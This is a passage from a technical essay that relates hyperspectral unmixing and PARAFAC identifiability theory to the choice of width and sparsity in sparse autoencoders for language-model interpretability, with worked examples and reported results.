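EDAA ranks first with both references, but Endnet falls from third place to last. Endnet's error for grass rises from 18 to 31 points, although neither reference splits or merges grass. The pure-pixel method's error is lower with six materials, mostly because abundances are smaller on average when more materials share a pixel. Its error is close to 60% of the equal-shares maximum in both columns.

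In an older comparison of five other methods in *Hyperspectral Unmixing*, the method with the lowest abundance error also depends on the reference. Two methods tie when the reference has four materials, and a third is best when it has five or six. Another method recovers the most accurate spectra against all three references but ranks fourth of the five on abundances each time.

### Counting eigenvalues

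Analysts usually estimate the number of materials from the eigenvalues of the bands' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction. If R materials mix linearly and their abundances sum to one, the noise-free pixels vary in at most R − 1 directions. If the noise has variance σ² in every band, at most R − 1 eigenvalues exceed σ² and the others equal it, so the analyst counts those above σ² and adds one.

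With real data the boundary is blurred, and the methods differ in how they draw it:

- Virtual dimensionality compares the eigenvalues with those of the same matrix computed without subtracting the mean. Noise has a mean of zero, so the two sets should differ only where there is signal. The user has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms.
- HySime estimates the noise by predicting each band from all the others. It then keeps the directions whose removal would lose more signal than noise.
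- The eigen-gap method, which Halimi, Honeine and colleagues (2015) adapted to images in *Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension of Hyperspectral Images Using an Eigen-Gap Approach*, examines the gaps between successive eigenvalues. These shrink once only noise is left.
- Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random tables of the same size. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average random one of the same rank.

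Horn's method corrects for small samples. If 150 pupils take 24 unrelated tests, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the largest measured one will be close to (1 + √(24/150))² = 1.96. Keeping every eigenvalue above 1 would therefore give several factors, even though the tests share none.

Two reasonable methods can disagree on the same data. Suppose the 24 tests measure two factors that correlate at 0.8, with 12 tests for each and all loadings equal to 0.5. The two largest true eigenvalues are 6.15 and 1.35. With 150 pupils, the second sample eigenvalue averages about 1.6. Random tables give about 1.7 for the second eigenvalue, so parallel analysis tends to report one factor. But only 75% of each test's variance is noise here, and noise of that size produces eigenvalues up to about 1.5, so a method that estimates the noise first would tend to report two factors.

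Sampling error matters little in a large image: with the Urban scene's 94,249 pixels, it raises the largest noise eigenvalue by only about 8%. Real sensor noise is a greater problem because it differs between bands and is correlated across them, so a poor noise estimate can add or remove many components. *Unsupervised Diffusion and Volume Maximization-Based Clustering of Hyperspectral Images* (2022) describes virtual dimensionality as highly sensitive to small changes in the spectra and to the user's settings.

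Rare materials cause errors in the other direction. *Estimation of the Number of Endmembers in Hyperspectral Images Using Agglomerative Clustering* (2020) points out that common materials can hide them. If every pixel is pure, a material contributes to the eigenvalues in proportion to its share of the pixels. A metal roof that fills nine pixels of the Urban scene contributes one ten-thousandth of what it would if it filled the whole image, so its contribution can easily fall below the noise.

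A fixed target for explained variance has the same weakness. In simulations with known answers, *Unsupervised hyperspectral data mining and bioimaging by information entropy* (2022) found that keeping enough directions to explain 95% or 99% of the variance generally gave too few components.

### One material with many spectra

An eigenvalue test counts directions of variation, and one material can vary in several. Remote-sensing researchers call this endmember variability. Rasti and colleagues list changes in lighting, soil moisture and season among its causes, and note that a tree is made of leaves, branches and bark. The test may count wet and dry soil as two components, while someone mapping land use wants one.

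A simple remedy is to scale the spectra separately for each pixel, since shade mostly changes brightness. *An Augmented Linear Mixing Model to Address Spectral Variability for Hyperspectral Unmixing* reports that, on the Urban scene, two standard programs missed asphalt entirely, while one with scaling factors found it. Other methods represent each material with several spectra or treat its spectrum as a random variable.

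Garrett, Vishnu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* that a model with fewer endmembers has more variation within each of them. Their method therefore produces a tree of answers. It starts with one endmember for the whole scene. At each step, it tries splitting every current endmember in two and keeps the split that most reduces the error. The abundance of each parent must equal the sum of its children's abundances, so a pixel that is 60% vegetation at one level might be 40% grass and 20% trees at the next.

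Garrett and colleagues counted a material as missed if the angle between its estimated and reference spectra was more than 10° above the best angle any method achieved. With the four-material Urban reference, 7 of 12 methods and variants missed at least one material. With six, all 12 did. (Their text credits EDAA with finding all six, but their table lists two misses for it.)

The paper's own method did better with two more components than the reference has. Across eight scenes, the misses fell from four to one in one version and from five to one in the other. Part of this gain may be luck, because extra components give more chances of a match, but a laboratory scene with known contents suggests that part is real. With four components for that scene's four materials, one component mostly captured shadows and another blended sticks and moss. With six components, moss and shadow separated.

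The tree still needs a stopping point, and in these tests the user set a maximum number of components. No single tree can match all the Urban references, because the older four-material version groups asphalt with soil and metal with roofs, whereas the 2026 version groups asphalt with metal.

### A dictionary that is too narrow

The user of an SAE has to choose its width (the number of latents) and its sparsity level, L0 (the number of latents active on an input). Counting eigenvalues can't determine the width of an overcomplete dictionary, because activations with 768 entries give only 768 eigenvalues.

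In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) examine what happens when the dictionary has too few latents. Their smallest case has two features at right angles, f₁ and f₂, and a single latent. f₁ is present alone on 30% of inputs, both features are present on 10%, and neither is present on the rest, so f₂ never occurs without f₁. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

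Suppose the encoder and the dictionary use the same direction, and that direction makes an angle θ with f₁, tilted towards f₂. The expected squared error is then

0.3·sin²θ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2θ).

The error is 0.10 at θ = 0, where the latent matches f₁ exactly, and falls to a minimum of 0.07 at about 17°. Some tilt always helps because, for small angles, the error added on inputs with f₁ alone grows with θ², while the reduction in error on inputs with both features grows with θ. If both features occur on 30% of inputs and f₁ alone on 10%, the best angle is 40°, and the latent is nearly an even blend of the two features.

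Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. They found that an L1 penalty did not move the minimum, since the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. Training produced the same mixture. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent for f₁ contained a negative amount of f₂. When two features were positively correlated but each could occur alone, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing.

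Unlike the absorption described in the previous section, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and requires only that features be correlated. Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but a user who narrows the dictionary to avoid it will get more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner portions are in effect narrow dictionaries.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in a language model by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536. They added 64 latents to each SAE, trained it further alongside an unextended copy, and measured how far the old latents' directions had moved within the space of the new ones. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should leave the old latent. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was present at every width.

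The trend is better evidence than the failure to reach zero. The baseline was the same movement measured within the space of 64 random directions. Learned directions tend to lie where activations vary most, so old and new latents may overlap more than random directions do, even without hedging.

### A sparsity level that is too low

A sufficiently wide dictionary can still fail if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with artificial data made from 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three sparsity levels:

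| L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes several features, and those for common features suffer most |
| 11 | every latent matches one feature |
| 18 | many latents are correct, but others are mixtures |

A smaller example shows why a low L0 harms every latent. It has five features, with two active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 = 1.8. The latents for the other four features all picked up some of the first feature. On some inputs, the L0 limit excludes the first feature's latent, so the SAE can reduce the average error by adding a little of that feature to latents that are often active with it. If the correlation is negative, the SAE subtracts a little instead.

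In a language model, nearly every feature is correlated with others, so the damage affects latents throughout the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

Reconstruction error can't reveal the problem. In the 50-feature test with L0 = 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to five active latents, had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. Researchers often compare types of SAE by plotting error against sparsity, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary here.

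Agreement between training runs doesn't solve this either, because a low L0 can favour the same mixtures in every run. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, stability alone would have favoured the lowest k they tried.

#### Finding the right level on a real model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that does not require knowing the true features. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest at the correct L0. In the 50-feature test, the minimum was at an L0 of 11.

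For Gemma-2-2B, they report that the level chosen this way coincides with the best performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a known property of the text. This result matters because the similarity measure doesn't use the probing labels. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

EDAA uses a similar criterion for minerals and towns. It runs 50 times, keeps the runs whose error is within 5% of the best, and selects the run in which the two most similar endmembers are furthest apart. This worked well on the scenes above, but it is based on an assumption that the true components are dissimilar. Grass and trees in the Urban reference are only 15° apart, a cosine of 0.97. If a language model's true features include many such pairs, the lowest average similarity may not occur at the correct L0.

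Starting with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to the correct 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong.

### Splitting without an obvious end

Features tend to keep splitting as an SAE gets wider, much as "asphalt road" became asphalt and soil. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether this process reaches a natural set of basic features. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others were finer versions of latents it already had.

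They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a wider dictionary need not consist of more basic parts, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because the second SAE has its own width and would try to split any vectors it was given into parts.

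Some concepts may have no natural number of parts. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) consider concepts that fill a curved region, which many different dictionaries can describe. A circle is the simplest case. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with all times equally common, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time. Six evenly spaced latents explain 91% of the variance, 12 explain 98% and 24 explain 99.4%. The unexplained part shrinks roughly fourfold with each doubling, so the dictionary is never complete. Rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the explained variance unchanged, so the data don't determine their positions either.

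If two latents may be active at once, three directions 120° apart reconstruct every point perfectly. Any larger set also does if its neighbouring directions are less than 180° apart, so we can't tell from the reconstruction whether the day has three parts or thirty.

### A number to discover or a resolution to choose

The strongest case for a single right number comes from data in which separate components really exist. *EB-gMCR* (Chang and Chen, 2025) treats the number of chemicals in a set of mixtures as unknown. Each sample contains at most k chemicals from a larger pool, and the method looks for the smallest set of chemicals that can describe all the samples. On simulated mixtures of up to 256 chemicals, its count was within 4% of the true number. It also recovered the correct number in two public sets of spectra.

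The proofs require that no group of up to 2k spectra can nearly cancel out, and that every chemical present is strong enough to detect. The simplest description is then the true one if the samples are noiseless and sufficiently varied. If the samples are noisy and the pool is unknown, the proof relies on a conjecture unless each sample contains a single chemical.

The time-of-day circle violates the first requirement. With k = 2, any four directions must be linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Hierarchies violate the requirement for varied samples. To identify a component, the proof relies on two samples that share only that component, but any two labrador tokens also share "dog". Choosing the code with the fewest activations would then give the wrong answer, since the correct code for the 20 dog tokens in the previous section uses 25 activations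 and the absorbed code uses 20.

Language models probably contain hierarchies, so dictionary width is better understood as a choice of resolution. A dictionary with one latent for dogs and a dictionary with a latent for each breed can both be accurate, just as surveying paved land and surveying roofing materials require different versions of the Urban reference. But some widths are worse than others. When a narrow dictionary hedges, its latents include pieces of features they are not supposed to represent, so it does not give an accurate coarse description.

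The evidence for a correct sparsity level (L0) is stronger, though it comes mainly from artificial data and one language model. That level also depends on the dictionary's resolution. If features are nested, a labrador token has one active feature in a dictionary that stops at "dog" and two in a dictionary that also includes "labrador". A researcher would therefore have to search for L0 again whenever she changes the dictionary's width.

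## Three amino acids and the uniqueness gained from a third kind of variation

The methods so far start from a single table, so they need an assumption about the components, such as sparsity or a small volume, to choose among the solutions that fit. Chemists can sometimes avoid such assumptions by recording a stack of tables. If the amounts of the components change between the tables in the right way, only one solution fits, and the components need not be sparse, independent or even non-negative.

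The usual teaching example consists of five solutions of the amino acids tryptophan, tyrosine and phenylalanine. It is associated with *PARAFAC*, a tutorial by Bro (1997) that explained the method to chemists. All three amino acids fluoresce, meaning they absorb ultraviolet light and emit light at longer wavelengths. According to rrcov3way's *Amino acids fluorescence data*, the instrument excited each sample at wavelengths from 240 to 300 nanometres and recorded the emission from 250 to 450 nanometres, both in steps of one nanometre. Each sample therefore gives a table of 201 by 61 numbers.

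### Why two samples are enough

The excitation wavelength affects how brightly a compound glows, but not the shape of its emission spectrum. One compound's contribution to a sample is therefore a product of an emission value, an excitation value and an amount. For r compounds, the table for sample k is

X_k = A D_k Bᵀ,

where the columns of A are the emission spectra, the columns of B are the excitation spectra, and D_k is a diagonal matrix with the amounts in that sample. A and B are the same for every sample. This is the PARAFAC model (short for parallel factor analysis), which Richard Harshman published in 1970 for use in psychology.

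With one sample, the matrix T from the earlier sections is still free, because A and B can absorb it. Now take two samples that both contain all the compounds, and assume that no spectrum is a mixture of the others. The chemist can compute

M = X₂X₁⁺ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁺

from the measurements alone. (The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse if the table is square and invertible.) Since A⁺A is the identity matrix, it follows that

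MA = A (D₂D₁⁻¹).

Each column of A is thus an eigenvector of M, a vector that M rescales without turning. Its eigenvalue is the compound's amount in sample 2 divided by its amount in sample 1. If these ratios all differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale, so the emission spectra are identifiable. Least squares then gives the excitation spectra.

A case with two compounds and two wavelengths of each kind shows this in numbers. The emission spectra are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the excitation spectra are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Sample 1 contains one unit of each compound, and sample 2 contains two units of the first and one of the second:

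| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 7, 5 | 3, 3 |
| X₂ | 13, 8 | 5, 4 |
| M = X₂X₁⁻¹ | 2.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

M turns (3, 1) into (6, 2) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so its eigenvectors give both spectra and its eigenvalues give the ratios 2 and 1. M turns a mixture such as (2, 1) into (3.5, 1.5), which points in a different direction, so (2, 1) cannot be a component.

If sample 2 were a diluted copy of sample 1, all the ratios would be equal, every vector would be an eigenvector, and the data would again not determine T. Harshman and Lundy, in an article also titled *PARAFAC*, attribute the uniqueness to "parallel proportional profiles", meaning that the same components appear in every table but in different proportions.

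Real measurements contain noise, and two samples may not be enough to overcome it. Eigenvector Research's *History Multiway Chemistry* (2020) reports that the eigenvector method of the 1980s could return solutions with imaginary numbers, and that many later papers aimed to fix this. A least-squares PARAFAC fit uses all the samples at once.

### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal found a more general condition in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, state the result as follows. If C is the matrix of amounts, with one row per sample, the solution is unique when

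k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2.

For three amino acids, the right-hand side is 8. Their spectra differ enough that k_A and k_B are both 3. GCPDecompositions' *Amino Acids* lists the concentrations in each sample, including one sample with only tryptophan, one with only tyrosine and one with all three amino acids. The rows of C for these three samples are enough to make its columns independent, so k_C is also 3 and k_A + k_B + k_C is 9.

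Two samples with different ratios have k_C = 2, which gives 8 and just meets the condition. A single sample has k_C = 1, which gives 7.

The condition can hold even when there are more components than dimensions. In a 6 × 6 × 6 array, three k-ranks of 6 add up to 18, which is enough for eight components. Sidiropoulos and Bro (2000) extended the condition to arrays with four or more kinds of variation, where it becomes easier to meet. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a solution that fails it may still be unique.

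### Measuring one substance among unknown ones

Uniqueness allows a chemist to measure one compound in a mixture without knowing what else it contains. *Anden ordens kalibrering i praksis* ("Second-order calibration in practice") (Bro, Engelsen and Nørgaard, 2013) demonstrates this on four of the amino acid samples. It assumes that the chemist knows only that the first sample is pure tryptophan at 2.67 micromolar.

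A three-component fit gave the first sample scores of 27,834, 5 and −8. The first component therefore had to be tryptophan, with a score of 27,834 corresponding to 2.67 micromolar. Rescaling the other samples' scores on this component by the same factor gave values close to their true tryptophan concentrations of 0, 1.58 and 0.88 micromolar. The small negative score also shows that the fit did not rely on a non-negativity constraint.

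An older method shows why the unknown substances don't interfere with the measurement. The chemist subtracts a growing multiple of the pure sample's table from the mixture's table. When she has subtracted exactly the amount of tryptophan in the mixture, the rank of the remainder drops by one, whatever else the mixture contains. She could not detect this drop if she had only a single number, or even a single spectrum, per sample.

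The advantage also holds outside prepared solutions. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (2014) reports measuring the same three amino acids in cell culture and human plasma, even though signals from three unknown substances interfered. The chemist still has to choose the number of components, which Bro and colleagues say is far from straightforward.

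### When the three-way model fails

PARAFAC requires each compound to have the same profile in every table. Fluorescence data usually come close to meeting this requirement, but only while the signal is proportional to the concentration. Some of the excitation light also scatters off the sample and reaches the detector at its original wavelength. This signal moves along the emission axis as the excitation wavelength changes, so it does not fit the model, and chemists often remove it from the data. *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* therefore promises a chemical interpretation only in an ideal case where the compounds vary independently.

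In chromatography, compounds leave the column at slightly different times from run to run. Schneide and colleagues explain that ordinary curve resolution tolerates these shifts because it stacks the runs into one tall table, where all runs share the same mass spectra but each has its own time profiles. This leaves T free, because each run's time profiles can compensate for any mixing of the spectra.

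Their own method restores uniqueness by applying PARAFAC's constraint to Fourier amplitudes, which stay the same when a time profile shifts. A Fourier transform splits the profile into these amplitudes, which describe its shape, and phases, which contain its position. The method requires the amplitudes to match across runs and then puts the phases back. This is the more constrained method from their retraining experiment.

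Proportional amounts cause a different failure. If a reaction always produces two compounds in the same ratio, their eigenvalues are equal and the data are not enough to separate them, although a third compound with another ratio remains identifiable. Bro, Harshman and colleagues, in *Modeling multi-way data with linearly dependent loadings*, handle such cases by building the dependence into the model. The resulting model suits the data better, but someone has to know or guess the dependence.

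### Crosscoders only stack the tables

A table of activations from one layer varies over activation entries and tokens. A third kind of variation could come from recording activations for the same tokens at several layers, in several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) or in several models. It could also come from several versions of the same text.

The crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, already combines layers or models. It computes one shared code for each token and has a separate dictionary for every layer. It might therefore seem to gain the uniqueness of PARAFAC, but a short derivation shows that it does not. If W_l is the dictionary for layer l and H contains the shared codes, then, leaving out the offsets,

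X_l = W_l H = (W_l T)(T⁻¹H)

for every layer l and any invertible T. Because each W_l is free, it can absorb T. The crosscoder is in the same position as a chemist who stacks shifted chromatograms, and only its sparsity rule and non-negative codes limit the choice of T. Both still permit absorption, which can happen in every layer at once.

Stacking the twelve layers of GPT-2 does increase the number of measurements per token from 768 to 9,216. This may reduce uncertainty about the code for a given dictionary, but it does not determine the dictionary itself.

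Crosscoders that compare two models have additional structure, because a latent that exists in only one model must have a zero direction in the other. If the directions of the shared latents are linearly independent in the second model, the latents exclusive to the first can mix only with one another, since any shared part would give them a nonzero direction in the second. The shared latents can still pick up parts of the exclusive ones. Sorensen and Sidiropoulos derive uniqueness conditions for this type of problem in *Multi-Set Low-Rank Factorizations With Shared and Unshared Components*, but an overcomplete dictionary would violate the linear independence assumed above.

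### What PARAFAC would require of a network

A PARAFAC version of the crosscoder would use a single dictionary W for all layers and let each layer change only the scale of the dictionary's directions, so that W_l = W D_l. Whether this constraint is realistic depends on where the third kind of variation comes from.

Layers are a plausible source of the third kind of variation, since each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activations it receives, and a direction can persist from one layer to the next. But later layers can also rotate a feature, which would be equivalent to a shifted peak. Features can also rotate between checkpoints. Separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so their directions cannot be compared until someone aligns the models.

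With several versions of a text, the model and layer are fixed, so the dictionary is the same for every version. The difficulty is in the codes, because PARAFAC would require a rewrite to multiply a feature's strength by the same factor in every text. Features that the rewrite doesn't change would all have a ratio of 1 and would stay mixed together. Translating texts into French could therefore isolate a language feature, but it wouldn't separate the features for dogs and poetry.

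The number of latents is another obstacle. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, the dictionary's k-rank is at most 768 and the codes' is at most 4,096. Kruskal's condition would then require the third kind of variation to have a k-rank of at least 3,330, which takes at least that many layers or versions of each text. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may be enough, but twelve layers are far too few to guarantee uniqueness by this condition.

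### Learning from the differences between texts

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) use pairs of texts without assuming fixed factors. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". Both phrases involve five concepts, but only three change. If activations are linear in the concepts, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the two that stay the same.

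A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) therefore reconstructs the difference between two activations instead of either activation. Its encoder and decoder are both linear apart from an offset, and training limits the average number of latents that are active per difference. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of all concepts that change in some pair are linearly independent.
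3. The changes span every direction in the space of these concepts.
4. For each such concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes to every other one, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The first three assumptions alone identify the concepts only up to an invertible matrix, which is T again. Adding the fourth, a sparsity limit set to the true average number of changes, identifies them up to order and scale. The proof shows that any other mixing raises the average number of active latents above the limit.

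Pairs may differ in many concepts at once. With three concepts, for example, it is enough that some pairs differ in the first and second, some in the first and third, and some in the second and third. Concepts may be correlated, as long as they do not always change together.

The assumption of continuous sizes matters for concepts that are either present or absent. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs change only the language, 10 change only the gender and 50 change both, always by the same amount. Representing these pairs with the correct latents, one for language and one for gender, takes 40 + 10 + 100 = 150 activations. A latent for "language" and one for "both" take only 40 + 20 + 50 = 110, because a change of gender alone is "both" minus "language". The sparser answer is wrong, even though the pairs meet every other assumption. Differences between real activations vary somewhat even for the same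 change of wording, but nobody has shown that they vary enough to prevent this error.

#### Results on language models

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They scored each method by how strongly its latents correlated with known concept labels, with 1 as a perfect match. These are some of the results for Gemma, where GemmaScope is a set of SAEs that Google released and the linear probe is a classifier trained on the labels:

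| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

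The result for two correlated concepts is the best evidence for the theorem, because correlation can lead an ordinary SAE to mix them. The language test is less informative because only one concept changes, so there is nothing to mix. On the more realistic data sets in the last four rows, the advantage over GemmaScope is smaller. For refusal it is 0.01, well within the reported variation of 0.04, and for biographies it is smaller than the variation of 0.21. A probe with labels does better on all four.

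Joshi and colleagues also used the latents' directions to steer activations. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations still worked on words for household objects, where SAE directions did no better than simple baselines. In generated text, their gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's did. They used gender labels to find the gender latent, so this part was not fully unsupervised.

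The theorem assumes exactly one latent per changing concept, but the experiments with language models used as many latents as the activation has entries. Adding latents substantially lowered the match with the labels but improved steering, so better steering is not reliable evidence of better identification.

They suggest that users can make pairs by sampling any two texts from a data set. Such pairs are easy to collect, but two random sentences can differ in topic, grammar, tone and much else. The number of concepts that change in at least one pair could soon exceed the number of activation entries, and the second assumption would fail. The theorem is more convincing for a set of rewrites restricted to a few dozen concepts, which avoids the problem of overcomplete dictionaries by leaving out most concepts.

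#### Other sources of identifiability

Joshi and colleagues also compare their result with two others that use additional information about the data. Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use several data sets, each selected for a particular concept, and recover the subspaces that contain the concepts. They recover these only up to a linear transformation, so in theory their method determines less than an SSAE does. Goyal and colleagues (2025) train on contrasts to find concepts that mediate a model's behaviour. Their method guarantees identifiability but doesn't provide steering directions.

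Paired texts do not always contribute to uniqueness. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts given the text. They test 12 versions of a method that separates this mixture, and evaluate the results using pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The method relies on sparsity, not the pairs, to choose a solution, and they acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice.

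### A test of the three-way model on activations

A first check on existing crosscoders would take little compute. For each latent, a researcher can measure the cosine similarity between its directions in two layers and the ratio of their lengths. PARAFAC would require cosines close to 1 and ratios that differ between latents. The check would show only whether the crosscoder's own latents fit this pattern, since a different T could make them fit better or worse.

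A direct test would use rewritten texts. She could write a thousand short texts in at least four versions each, varying formality, politeness and certainty by different degrees, and record one layer's activation at the last token. The procedure would then be:

1. Reduce the activations to a small number of leading directions, chosen to cover the differences between versions.
2. Compute the matrix M from versions 1 and 2, and again from versions 3 and 4.
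3. Compare the eigenvectors. Under the three-way model, both matrices have the same ones, although their eigenvalues differ.
4. Fit PARAFAC to all versions and compare its error on new texts with that of a model whose codes are free in every version.

Complex eigenvalues would be a warning, as they were for the chemists, because the ratio of two amounts is always a real number. They could come from noise or from features that do not change in proportion. Repeating the test with more texts would help tell these apart, since the effect of noise should shrink but the effect of such features would not.

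As a control, she could shuffle the texts within each version so that they no longer match across versions. The shared eigenvectors should then disappear. If they remain, they come from some general property of the activations and not from the rewrites. She should also include features whose strength she knows, such as formality as rated by human readers, to check that a reproducible eigenvector corresponds to something real.

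## Dictionaries with more components than dimensions

PARAFAC can identify more components than there are dimensions, but it needs data with a third axis besides samples and dimensions. An SAE is normally trained on a single table of activations, and the earlier uniqueness proofs for a single table don't apply when components outnumber dimensions. Researchers in sparse coding found other conditions that guarantee uniqueness, which depend on how few components are active in each sample.

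### Where the earlier proofs fail

In unmixing and curve resolution, any two exact solutions differ by an invertible matrix T, and the minimum-volume proof works by limiting the determinant of T. This relies on the components being linearly independent, so that each sample has only one code for a given W.

*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) shows that when a dictionary W is overcomplete, different codes can produce the same activations. If B is any table of codes with WB = 0, then W(H + B) = WH. When the components are linearly independent, B must be zero. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the codes that produce a zero activation form a space of at least 3,328 dimensions. Another solution can add a different element of this space to each sample's code, and no single matrix T describes the change.

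The smallest example is three unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another:

d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (0.87, −0.5), d₃ = (−0.87, −0.5).

The three dictionary vectors add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same activation. If only one vector is active at a time, only the first code is possible. Such data also reveal the dictionary, since they lie on three rays and each latent has to point along one of them.

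With two active vectors, the code is ambiguous if weights can be negative, because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. If weights cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, the code is unique for this dictionary because every activation lies between two neighbouring vectors. But if the data fill the whole plane, the dictionary itself is no longer identifiable, because any rotation of the three vectors fits equally well, as in the time-of-day example.

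### Spark, coherence and restricted isometry

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, which is one more than the k-rank in Kruskal's condition. If the spark is greater than 2k, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer active latents. This is because two different codes of this kind for the same activation would differ in at most 2k entries, and the dictionary would map their difference to zero, so 2k or fewer directions would be linearly dependent. The three vectors above have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most one active latent.

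In a typical random dictionary with 768 dimensions, any 768 directions are linearly independent. The spark is then 769, which guarantees a unique code with up to 384 active latents. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, and the spark doesn't account for noise. Eighty directions can be independent and still so close to dependent that a small error changes the code substantially.

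Coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, usually written μ. If μ(s − 1) < 1, any s directions are independent, because each direction's overlaps with the others add up to less than its overlap with itself. Setting s = 2k gives the guarantee

μ(2k − 1) < 1.

The coherence of an overcomplete dictionary cannot fall below the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is √((4,096 − 768)/(768 × 4,095)) = 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents. Nelson and colleagues ran an SAE of this size with 40 active latents. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues used 32 in a dictionary of 24,576 on the same model, where the guarantee covers at most 14.

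Trained dictionaries do worse than this minimum. A single pair of latents with a cosine of at least one third reduces the guarantee to one active latent, and the latents "labrador and dog" and "poodle and dog" from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.5.

The restricted isometry property is a condition on whole groups of directions. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero entries. If this holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, two different codes with k active latents cannot give the same activation. A smaller δ keeps their activations further apart, which limits the damage from noise.

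This property can hold far beyond the coherence limit. That limit is based on the worst case, in which all overlaps are as large as possible and reinforce one another, whereas in a random dictionary they have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Shi and colleagues explain that the coherence argument works for only about √m active components in m dimensions. Random dictionaries need a number of dimensions proportional to k·ln(d/k) when k of their d components are active. For 40 active components out of 4,096, k·ln(d/k) is 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is no more than about 4.

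Trained dictionaries are not random, though, and if two latents have cosine similarity c, then δ is at least c. Nelson and colleagues say it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such conditions.

A dictionary that fails the conditions for these guarantees may still give unique codes on most inputs. The guarantees cover all of the roughly 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports of size 40, but real text can use only a tiny fraction of them. If two dog latents overlap heavily, their weights may be uncertain on tokens about dogs, but the overlap does not affect tokens on which neither is active.

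Even if the code is unique, an SAE's encoder may not be able to compute it. For the three vectors in a plane, the correct weight of d₁ is the maximum of zero and two linear functions of the activation, but a single ReLU latent can compute only the maximum of zero and one linear function.

### When the dictionary is unknown too

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, so the data must contain enough different supports. For example, suppose the four components in a three-dimensional space are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and two are active in each sample. Samples with the same support lie in one plane, so there are six planes. Each component lies on three of them, and no other direction lies on more than two. Therefore, if every plane contains at least two of four candidate directions, those four must be the true components.

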